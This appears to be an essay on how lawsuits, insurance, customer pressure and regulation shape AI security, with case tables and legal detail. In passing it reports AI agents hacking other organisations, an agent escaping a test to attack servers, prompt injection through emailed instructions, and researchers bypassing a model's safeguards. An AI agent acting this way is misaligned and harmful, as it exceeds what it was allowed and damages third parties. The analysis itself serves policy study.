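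A judge can sometimes act before trial. On 28 September, in a suit it had filed in June, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Courts can decide such requests within weeks. They usually require the plaintiff to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is hard to do when the legal theory is new.

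### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Congress could settle some of these questions nationally. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 1 October 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, so it is poorly suited to cases where nobody told the agent to hack anything.

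Including operators in a liability law could matter a good deal to deployers. If a retailer were liable whenever its agent broke into another company's computer, it would want a supplier that accepted some of the risk. Larger deployers could probably negotiate such terms, but a small business would be more likely to get the same standard contract as before and carry more liability.

The bill has very little time, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't become law by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Both sponsors will still be senators, and the new Democratic majorities may be more receptive.

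AI companies cannot yet be sure what they would owe. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). This suggests that past court decisions are a poor guide to how much an agent's mistakes could cost, though it isn't a prediction that Anthropic will lose such cases.

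### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is broader, though it would do little for the retailer's customers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

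A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes this defence. That defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which is well known in the industry. Developers would do better to argue that people aren't entitled to expect complete resistance to it.

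Manufacturers can also be liable for harm caused by a missing security update while the product remains under their control. They aren't liable if they supplied the necessary update and the owner failed to install it. The duty to supply updates comes mainly from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and not from the directive itself. The Act's main requirements apply from December 2027.

If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A company can't reduce its liability merely because a hacker exploited the defect, and it can't use a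 contract to exclude a victim's rights.

Only individuals can claim compensation, so the retailer could not. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. A customer might therefore have a claim if the retailer's agent deleted her family photographs, but probably not if it sent her address and order history to a criminal, unless the leak made her ill.

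She could instead sue under the EU's data protection law, which covers distress as well as financial loss. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the company must prove its security was appropriate. But the sums can be small. In 2024 Germany's top civil court suggested that about €100 might compensate a Facebook user for losing control of personal data. She can sue companies that control or process the data, but possibly not a developer that only supplied a model for the retailer to run on its own machines.

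Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The directive could also have helped people claim for losses that the product rules leave out, where national law already recognised those losses. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

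Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to turn the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, so the first cases under the new rules will probably take several years to produce clear guidance. Someone harmed by an AI service that changes every month may first have to establish which version harmed them and when it went on sale.

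### How long data-breach suits take and what they change

Lawsuits over ordinary data breaches give some idea of what to expect from lawsuits over AI security. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds that a company would be sued were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered them free credit monitoring. Companies settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a court had certified a class action.

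Companies that offer credit monitoring may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the offer may not explain the whole difference in how often they are sued. But if it does deter lawsuits, a company can reduce its legal risk by helping victims notice fraud, without repairing the weakness that another attacker could use.

The largest cases have tended to settle within about two years, with some promise of better security:

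| Company | Breach became public | Settlement announced | Security commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | December 2013 | March 2015 (15 months) | A security chief, staff training and a written security programme |
| Equifax | September 2017 | July 2019 (22 months) | At least $1 billion on security over five years |
| T-Mobile | August 2021 | July 2022 (11 months) | An extra $150 million on security in 2022 and 2023 |

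These are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of lawsuits change a company's security. That share is hard to measure because many settlements describe the promised measures only in confidential documents. A company might also have made the same improvements without a lawsuit, especially if regulators were investigating the same breach, as they were at Equifax.

The dates in the table also leave out appeals. Objections from class members kept the Equifax settlement from taking effect until January 2022, more than four years after the breach became public. The delay mattered more to the victims than to Equifax's security, which the company had begun to improve long before then.

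Even a large settlement may cost a company little per victim. T-Mobile paid $350 million over a breach that affected about 76.6 million people, or roughly $4.60 each before lawyers' fees. The payment was less than 0.5% of its revenue that year. In November 2022, four months after the company announced the settlement, an attacker began taking data on another 37 million customers, which T-Mobile noticed in January. The first lawsuit hadn't fixed the company's security in time to prevent the second breach, but that doesn't show the new security spending was wasted, because it had barely had time to work.

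## Whether customers, investors and insurers penalise poor security

A lawsuit over a breach can take years. Customers, investors and insurers can react much faster, and they don't have to prove anything in court. But they can reward good security only if they can recognise it, and each cares mainly about its own losses.

### Why buyers may not pay for security

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000. Owners who value their sound cars at $8,000 won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain for sale and the price falls to $4,000. Buyers would still pay $10,000 for a sound car, but sellers can't convince them that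 a car is sound.

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that software buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they can't see, so a vendor that spends money on security may lose sales to one that doesn't. He added that software companies often gain most by reaching the market first and leaving security for later versions.

The argument applies well to AI agents. Suppose two companies sell email assistants. One charges $20 a month, and the other charges $23 because it keeps strangers' messages away from the model that makes decisions. Nobody attacks either product during a week's trial, so they seem equally safe. The more secure one may even seem worse, because it refuses some requests that the other carries out.

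An AI vendor may not know how its product will respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet, whereas the seller of a used car usually knows whether it is a lemon. Honest advertising would therefore only partly help buyers judge an AI product's security. A bank can hire specialists to attack an assistant before buying it, but a dental practice probably can't.

Better information wouldn't be enough either. The travel agency described earlier would bear only a tenth of the cost of a breach, so it would have little reason to pay for a safer booking assistant even if it knew exactly how unsafe its own was.

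### What customers have done after failures

Some customers react strongly to security failures. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product made by the software company Salesloft, and used them to take data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Salesforce and Google cut Drift's connections to their services, and Salesloft took the product offline in early September. Salesforce soon let Salesloft's other products reconnect, but not Drift.

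That is a severe penalty for a product built to work with other companies' software. Two large platforms were mainly responsible for imposing it, and they could protect hundreds of customers at once and had their own reputations to consider. A small vendor has good reason to fear losing access to Salesforce, but it's less clear who could impose a similar penalty on Google or OpenAI.

Some buyers hold back before anything goes wrong. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers temporarily because of their security risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations adopt AI cautiously. But the survey covered errors in general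 rather than security in particular, and a company that postpones every AI agent penalises careful vendors as much as careless ones.

Many buyers also neglect precautions within their own control. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites an IBM study in which 13% of surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no access controls for their AI systems. Companies without these controls probably hadn't examined their suppliers' security very closely either.

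### How investors react to breaches

Economists measure investors' reactions with an event study. They use past prices to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then compare the return around an announcement with the return they would have expected:

*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day the company announces a breach, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 3%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them across many companies, so that the effects of unrelated news mostly cancel out.

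In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues studied just under 200 attacks on listed US companies between 2005 and 2017. When attackers took customers' financial information, such as card numbers, share prices fell by about 1% over three days. Other attacks had no significant effect on average. The loss in market value was much larger than the direct costs of the attacks, which suggests investors also expected the companies to lose business. Sales growth did slow afterwards at large companies and retailers.

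Other estimates are smaller. Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson put the average fall at less than 0.3% in *Much Ado about Nothing* (2019), with a few catastrophic breaches as exceptions. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed the research in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and concluded that stock market reactions were becoming less damaging. Investors may have learned that most breaches cost a company little. If so, this signal gets weaker as breaches become more common.

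A few companies suffer much larger falls. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value in the week or so after it announced its 2017 breach, and took roughly two years to recover. It is hard to say how long the effect of a typical breach lasts, because much other news also moves a company's share price over a year or two.

Even a fall in share price that investors regard as serious may justify little spending on prevention. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cut its value by 1%, or $200 million. Avoiding that risk is worth $4 million a year to shareholders. If the breach would also cost customers $1 billion, avoiding it is worth another $20 million a year to them, but the share price reflects their losses only if investors expect the company to pay for them.

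A fall in the share price also shows what investors expect, not how managers respond. Part of the fall may even be because investors expect the company to spend more on security. Kamiya and colleagues offer better evidence of changed conduct. They found that companies hit by attacks on customers' financial information cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. Bonus cuts give managers a personal reason to care about security, but a board can give more attention to risk without anyone repairing the weakness that caused the breach.

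There is much less to measure for AI companies. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error. The error wasn't a security failure, and it is difficult to know how much of the fall it caused because Microsoft had announced a rival AI search product the day before.

OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when their agents broke into other organisations in 2026, so they had no public share price that could fall. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but too many other things affect Microsoft's share price for it to be a good substitute. Private investors can demand better security or offer worse terms in the next funding round, but outsiders rarely learn whether they have.

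### How an insurer can make a company more careful, or less

A typical cyber insurance policy pays for investigating a breach, restoring systems, lost business and legal claims. By itself, such cover can create moral hazard, where a company is less careful because its insurer will pay for its failures.

Suppose a logistics company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could steal $5 million of the company's money. Monitoring costs $60,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 4% to 2%, which prevents $100,000 a year in expected losses.

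| Insurance | Company's annual gain from monitoring, before its cost | Does it buy monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Cover for losses above the first $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| Full cover with a $100,000 discount for monitoring | $100,000 | Yes |

The insurer could also refuse to cover the company unless it has monitoring. Either way, the insurer has to check that the monitoring works, for example by sending an auditor or running a test attack.

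An insurer also sees failures at many companies. If 40 of its customers suffer similar thefts, it may notice which precautions the unaffected customers had taken. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims. The resulting best practices helped cut deaths sharply and made insurance easier to obtain.

Insurers care about the losses they have to pay for. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies take the harm they cause into account unless liability law already requires them to pay for it. If a company never has to compensate customers for leaking their home addresses, its insurer has little reason to prevent such a leak.

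### When insurance reduces harm

Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve matters and may make them worse. Trout expects the most improvement where an accident could cost more than the company owns and would mainly hurt people who aren't its customers. He expects much less from insurance against small product failures, because customers already punish those to some extent.

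Whether insurers achieve that improvement depends on several conditions:

- The policy is large enough to justify the effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
- The insurer specialises in the risk or is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The customers of a mutual keep the savings when losses fall.
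- The insurer has few competitors. Otherwise a rival can let it pay for safety research and then offer its newly careful customers a lower price.
- The law makes clear who pays, preferably without requiring proof of negligence. Otherwise hiring a good lawyer may reduce the insurer's costs more cheaply than preventing the accident would.
- Losses appear soon after the mistake that caused them, and they don't depend on criminals who change their methods.

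Insurance for US nuclear power plants meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and charges more for those it considers riskier. According to a 1981 calculation, insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that the insurers' figure turned out to be of the right order of magnitude, even though they had very little accident data.

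Most companies that deploy AI agents fit this model poorly. A dental practice needs only a small policy, so its insurer can't send an engineer to examine its appointment assistant. Frontier developers fit better because there are few of them and their failures could hurt many outsiders. The fit is still imperfect because criminals attack their systems, the technology changes every few months and the law is unsettled.

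Trout proposes requiring only frontier developers to carry insurance against named catastrophic risks, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. He would not let them meet the requirement through captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. The developers could form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

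A mutual would give OpenAI a direct reason to care about Anthropic's security, since OpenAI would help pay for Anthropic's failures. But with so few members, the mutual might struggle to stand up to a large one that refused an inspection or threatened to leave. Trout responds that no single member would control the board. That helps, but the members might still all agree on lax standards if each wanted to release products quickly.

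### What cyber insurance has achieved

Schwarcz and Wolff think the history of cyber insurance should make people sceptical. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which precautions worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

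The market did grow, but most insurers still set premiums largely by a company's revenue and industry. They generally assess security with a long questionnaire. From the answers, an insurer might learn whether a company encrypts its data, but not whether it does so properly. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same premium as before, like the logistics company with full cover and no discount. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers that tried to examine security more closely also risked losing customers to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

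Trout replies that even crude pricing can help. Premiums that rise with the scale of a company's AI use discourage it from deploying too many agents too quickly, just as paying for insurance by the mile gives a driver a reason to drive less, even if the insurer knows nothing about how well they drive. But such pricing doesn't give the company a reason to make each agent safer.

Insurers have priced cyber risk reasonably well in most years. Trout reports that in 2017 they paid out 32.4% of the premiums they collected, despite two enormous attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. A healthy figure is usually between 40% and 60%. Insurers' costs then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, mainly because of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Trout attributes the rise largely to the pandemic, when many people suddenly began working from home. Schwarcz and Wolff see it as evidence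 that insurers understood the threat poorly. Both could be right, since insurers are supposed to plan for unusual years. Either way, an insurer can make a steady profit without making its customers safer.

Multi-factor authentication, which both sides cite, is probably the best example of insurers spreading a useful precaution. It would have stopped the Instagram takeovers described earlier, and Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it lowers the risk of an account takeover by about 99%. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard, and Trout says insurers now broadly agree on requiring it.

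Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require multi-factor authentication but doubt that insurers can tell whether a company uses it properly. For instance, a company may switch it on for most staff and forget some old accounts. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois that had told Travelers it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said that the company had used it only on its firewall and not on its servers. The company agreed to the cancellation, so Travelers avoided paying, but Travelers had learned about the weakness too late to prevent the attack.

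Many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication only after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, although the technology was already well established. This supports the view that correction often waits for a large loss, though this loss was large for the insurance industry rather than the whole economy. Regulators and software companies were also pressing for multi-factor authentication, so insurers weren't the only cause of the change.

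Insurers' checks have improved since then. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through agreements with cloud companies that already hold much of the necessary information. This answers some of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism of questionnaires. Scanning an AI agent for vulnerability to prompt injection would be harder, because no scan can establish that the agent will resist every malicious message. An insurer could more easily check what the agent is allowed to do, and refuse to cover an agent that can both read emails from strangers and send money without approval.

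Insurers also limit what they can learn from failures. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of a breach and who, as described earlier, may discourage a full written account. As Schwarcz and Wolff point out, the insurer's claims data may then not show which safeguards were missing, so the insurer can't tell which precautions to require. This can make further breaches more likely, even if the lawyer's advice reduces the cost of the current claim.

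Trout agrees that this happens and thinks that only policy can fix it, by requiring companies to disclose more and by making liability clearer. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. This would help considerably, provided the company's own engineers could read the report. But companies might resist unless the law limited how plaintiffs could use the report.

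### Insurance for AI in 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is in policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues say this risk is largely unpriced, so insurers have little idea how much they could lose. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

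Silent cover can leave the insurer and the customer unsure what they have agreed. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, note that this may or may not include prompt injection. An attacker who emails instructions to a company's agent hasn't logged in to anything, and the agent may have permission to do everything it then does. Control incidents raise a similar difficulty because they involve no outside attacker. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after the summer's incidents. One issue was whether an autonomous AI system could count as a cyber attacker.

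Other insurers are excluding AI altogether. In January 2026 the company that drafts standard US liability policies introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI broadly enough to include systems that produce text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could then lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

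According to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions once approved. AIG, for instance, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

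The new standard exclusion applies to general liability policies, but companies usually insure against data breaches with a separate cyber policy. A retailer whose agent emails customer records to a thief may therefore still be covered. That could change, because the company that drafts the standard policies confirmed in July that it was considering new exclusions for AI agents.

An exclusion removes the moral hazard, because the company has to pay for its own failures. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the company or require better security, and it may leave a small company unable to compensate its victims.

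CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as prohibited. They don't seem to have treated AI that way so far, since Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. But most of these companies still had silent cover then, meaning that their policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, so the effect of exclusions will only become clear as they renew their policies.

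A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than agreed | The insurer and customer agree on a measure of accuracy or error |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; requires certification and quarterly outside tests |
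| AXA XL | Data poisoning and some legal violations | Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, comes closest to using insurance to improve security, because customers must pass outside tests to get cover. Its customers may be unusually careful companies that wanted a certificate to show buyers, so few claims wouldn't prove that the tests had made them safer. AXA XL's policy doesn't cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, a group that includes most small businesses.

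The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Amodei fears an attack that does $200 billion in damage, more than 600 times that amount. Insurers are especially wary of a fault in one widely used model that could produce thousands of claims at once.

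Insurers also lack a record of past losses to set prices from. Trout thinks people overstate this problem, because testers can attack an AI system cheaply before anything goes wrong, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Such tests can measure how often a known attack succeeds, but not how often criminals will try it or how much they will steal, so insurers still need data on actual losses. Testing is also harder when a developer restricts access to its strongest models. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

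The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that AI insurance will grow much as cyber insurance did, and that worries about it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right about the size of the market. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and if AI insurance follows the same course, it could become a large business without improving security much.

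### Proposals to make insurance work better

CSIS makes four proposals:

1. Build a national database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots do, and a law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. Convene state and federal officials to decide how broad AI exclusions should be. Insurers would have a deadline for stating whether each type of policy covers AI.
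3. Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, which would pay only after developers, insurers and the wider industry had paid their share.
4. License independent organisations to verify AI systems, and help develop the standards they would use.

Shared incident data would address a problem that held back cyber insurance for two decades, and Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting. CSIS argues that pooling AI incident data is safer than pooling data on software flaws because it gives attackers much less useful information. That is true of a report about a chatbot that gets a medical code wrong, but a report of a prompt injection attack that still works on a widely used agent would help attackers repeat it. The database's operators would therefore have to delay publishing some reports or leave out technical details.

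The deadline for insurers has a good precedent. From 2019 Lloyd's required its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. This led to some new exclusions, but customers could then see the gaps and buy separate cover. A business that knows its AI agent isn't insured also has more reason to restrict what the agent may do.

The backstop could weaken security if developers expected taxpayers to cover their largest losses. To limit this risk, CSIS proposes that companies pay first. In one version it cites, private cover would pay for about the first $500 million of losses, and then an industry fund in the low tens of billions would pay. A developer would then have a strong reason to prevent a $300 million loss, but much less reason to stop a $50 billion loss from growing to $100 billion.

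Independent verification could help buyers as well as insurers tell which of two email assistants is more secure. But certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

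CSIS would reduce that risk by having the government license the verifiers and protect their independence. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research, so CSIS isn't a neutral judge of it. Connecticut plans to test the approach from July 2027 by licensing up to five verifiers. Participation will be voluntary, and companies whose systems pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court. That gives them a reason to seek verification, but also to choose the most lenient verifier.

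## Whether regulators act soon enough and change conduct

Governments, unlike insurers, can order a careless company to change. They can get better security from AI companies in three ways: by enforcing general laws after a failure, setting security duties that apply before one, or persuading companies to make promises. In December 2026 the United States relied mainly on general laws and promises. The EU had passed much more detailed duties but postponed many of them.

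### Enforcing general laws after a failure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A company that misleads customers about its security is deceptive. Poor security is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit, a test much like the Hand formula. The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its network three times, and in 2015 an appeals court confirmed that the ban on unfair practices covers data security.

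The FTC can demand documents and testimony. A company that loses or settles usually must follow a 20-year order requiring a security programme and regular outside assessments. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation only if the company later breaks the order. Many state attorneys general are a more immediate threat because they can seek penalties straight away, such as up to $10,000 per violation in Texas.

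In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required appropriate security for personal data since May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. The fines can be slow. British Airways disclosed a theft of customers' card details in September 2018. The UK regulator proposed a fine of £183 million the next summer and imposed one of £20 million in October 2020. It noted that the airline had improved its security considerably by then.

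Orders to stop an activity work much faster. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Less than two weeks later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak among other concerns. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI had already fixed the bug before the order, so the order changed only how the company treated personal data.

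The US government has a similar power in trade law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month. No lawsuit could have moved that quickly, but the measure cut off every American customer, including those using the models to defend their own systems.

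### The EU's security duties

Two EU laws set security duties that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The AI Act covers certain uses of AI and the most capable general-purpose models, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general.

| Rule | Main security duty | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Resist outsiders' attempts to alter the system, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if built into regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
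| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test the model against attacks, reduce the largest risks, and protect the model and its servers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | None until the main duties apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates | 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |

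The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following official technical standards, which the European Commission requested in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Because the standards were late, legislators moved the dates in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the last approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the original deadline.

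The AI Act's main security duties for high-risk systems will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The delay is defensible, since a company can't easily follow a standard that nobody has written. But it also rewards companies that waited over those that prepared on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed its duties without fixing this.

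Most of the AI agents discussed so far aren't high-risk under the Act. A furniture retailer's support agent isn't, for example, even if it can email 50,000 customer records to a thief. The high-risk category includes systems that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure.

Frontier developers already have binding duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission can demand documents from them, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. On 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, it also gained the power to fine them. The Act may not have covered that attack, because its duties concern models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model used in the attack.

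The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the everyday problem because it will apply to AI assistants that people install on their computers, though generally not to services they use entirely through a browser. Manufacturers already have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Events inside a company's development environment are reportable only if they could compromise its products, according to Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026). A company may therefore not have to report an agent that escapes from a test and attacks somebody else's servers.

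From December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, usually at least five years. This should help with ordinary bugs, which too many manufacturers stop fixing once they have a newer product to sell. Prompt injection is harder to deal with, because an update can't fully remove it. Regulators would have to ban every assistant built on a language model if they counted it as a known exploitable flaw, but if they ignored it, the duty wouldn't cover the most distinctive security problem these products have. They will probably look at what the manufacturer did to limit the damage, but manufacturers don't yet know how much will be enough.

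### China's checks before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The authorities can keep a service off the market. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

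Most of the risks in that standard concern what a model says, including political content that the government forbids, so a model could easily pass and still obey instructions hidden in an email. China has since amended its Cybersecurity Law, which from January 2026 calls for monitoring of AI risks and allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious security failures. The Chinese system shows that a government can quickly require companies to get permission before they launch, but it is much weaker evidence that this requirement makes AI agents harder to hijack.

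### The White House accord

The US government relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, 78 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, empower the staff who oversee them, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball reported two days later that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated an early version before the meeting, so the companies partly wrote their own terms.

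The accord's first deadline is 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

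A White House task force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The task force cannot impose penalties itself, but companies that remember the June export controls may hesitate to ignore it.

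In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. The accord arrived faster than a law would have. A public promise can also become enforceable without anyone intending it. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, the FTC or a state can sue it for deception, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier statements about its testing.

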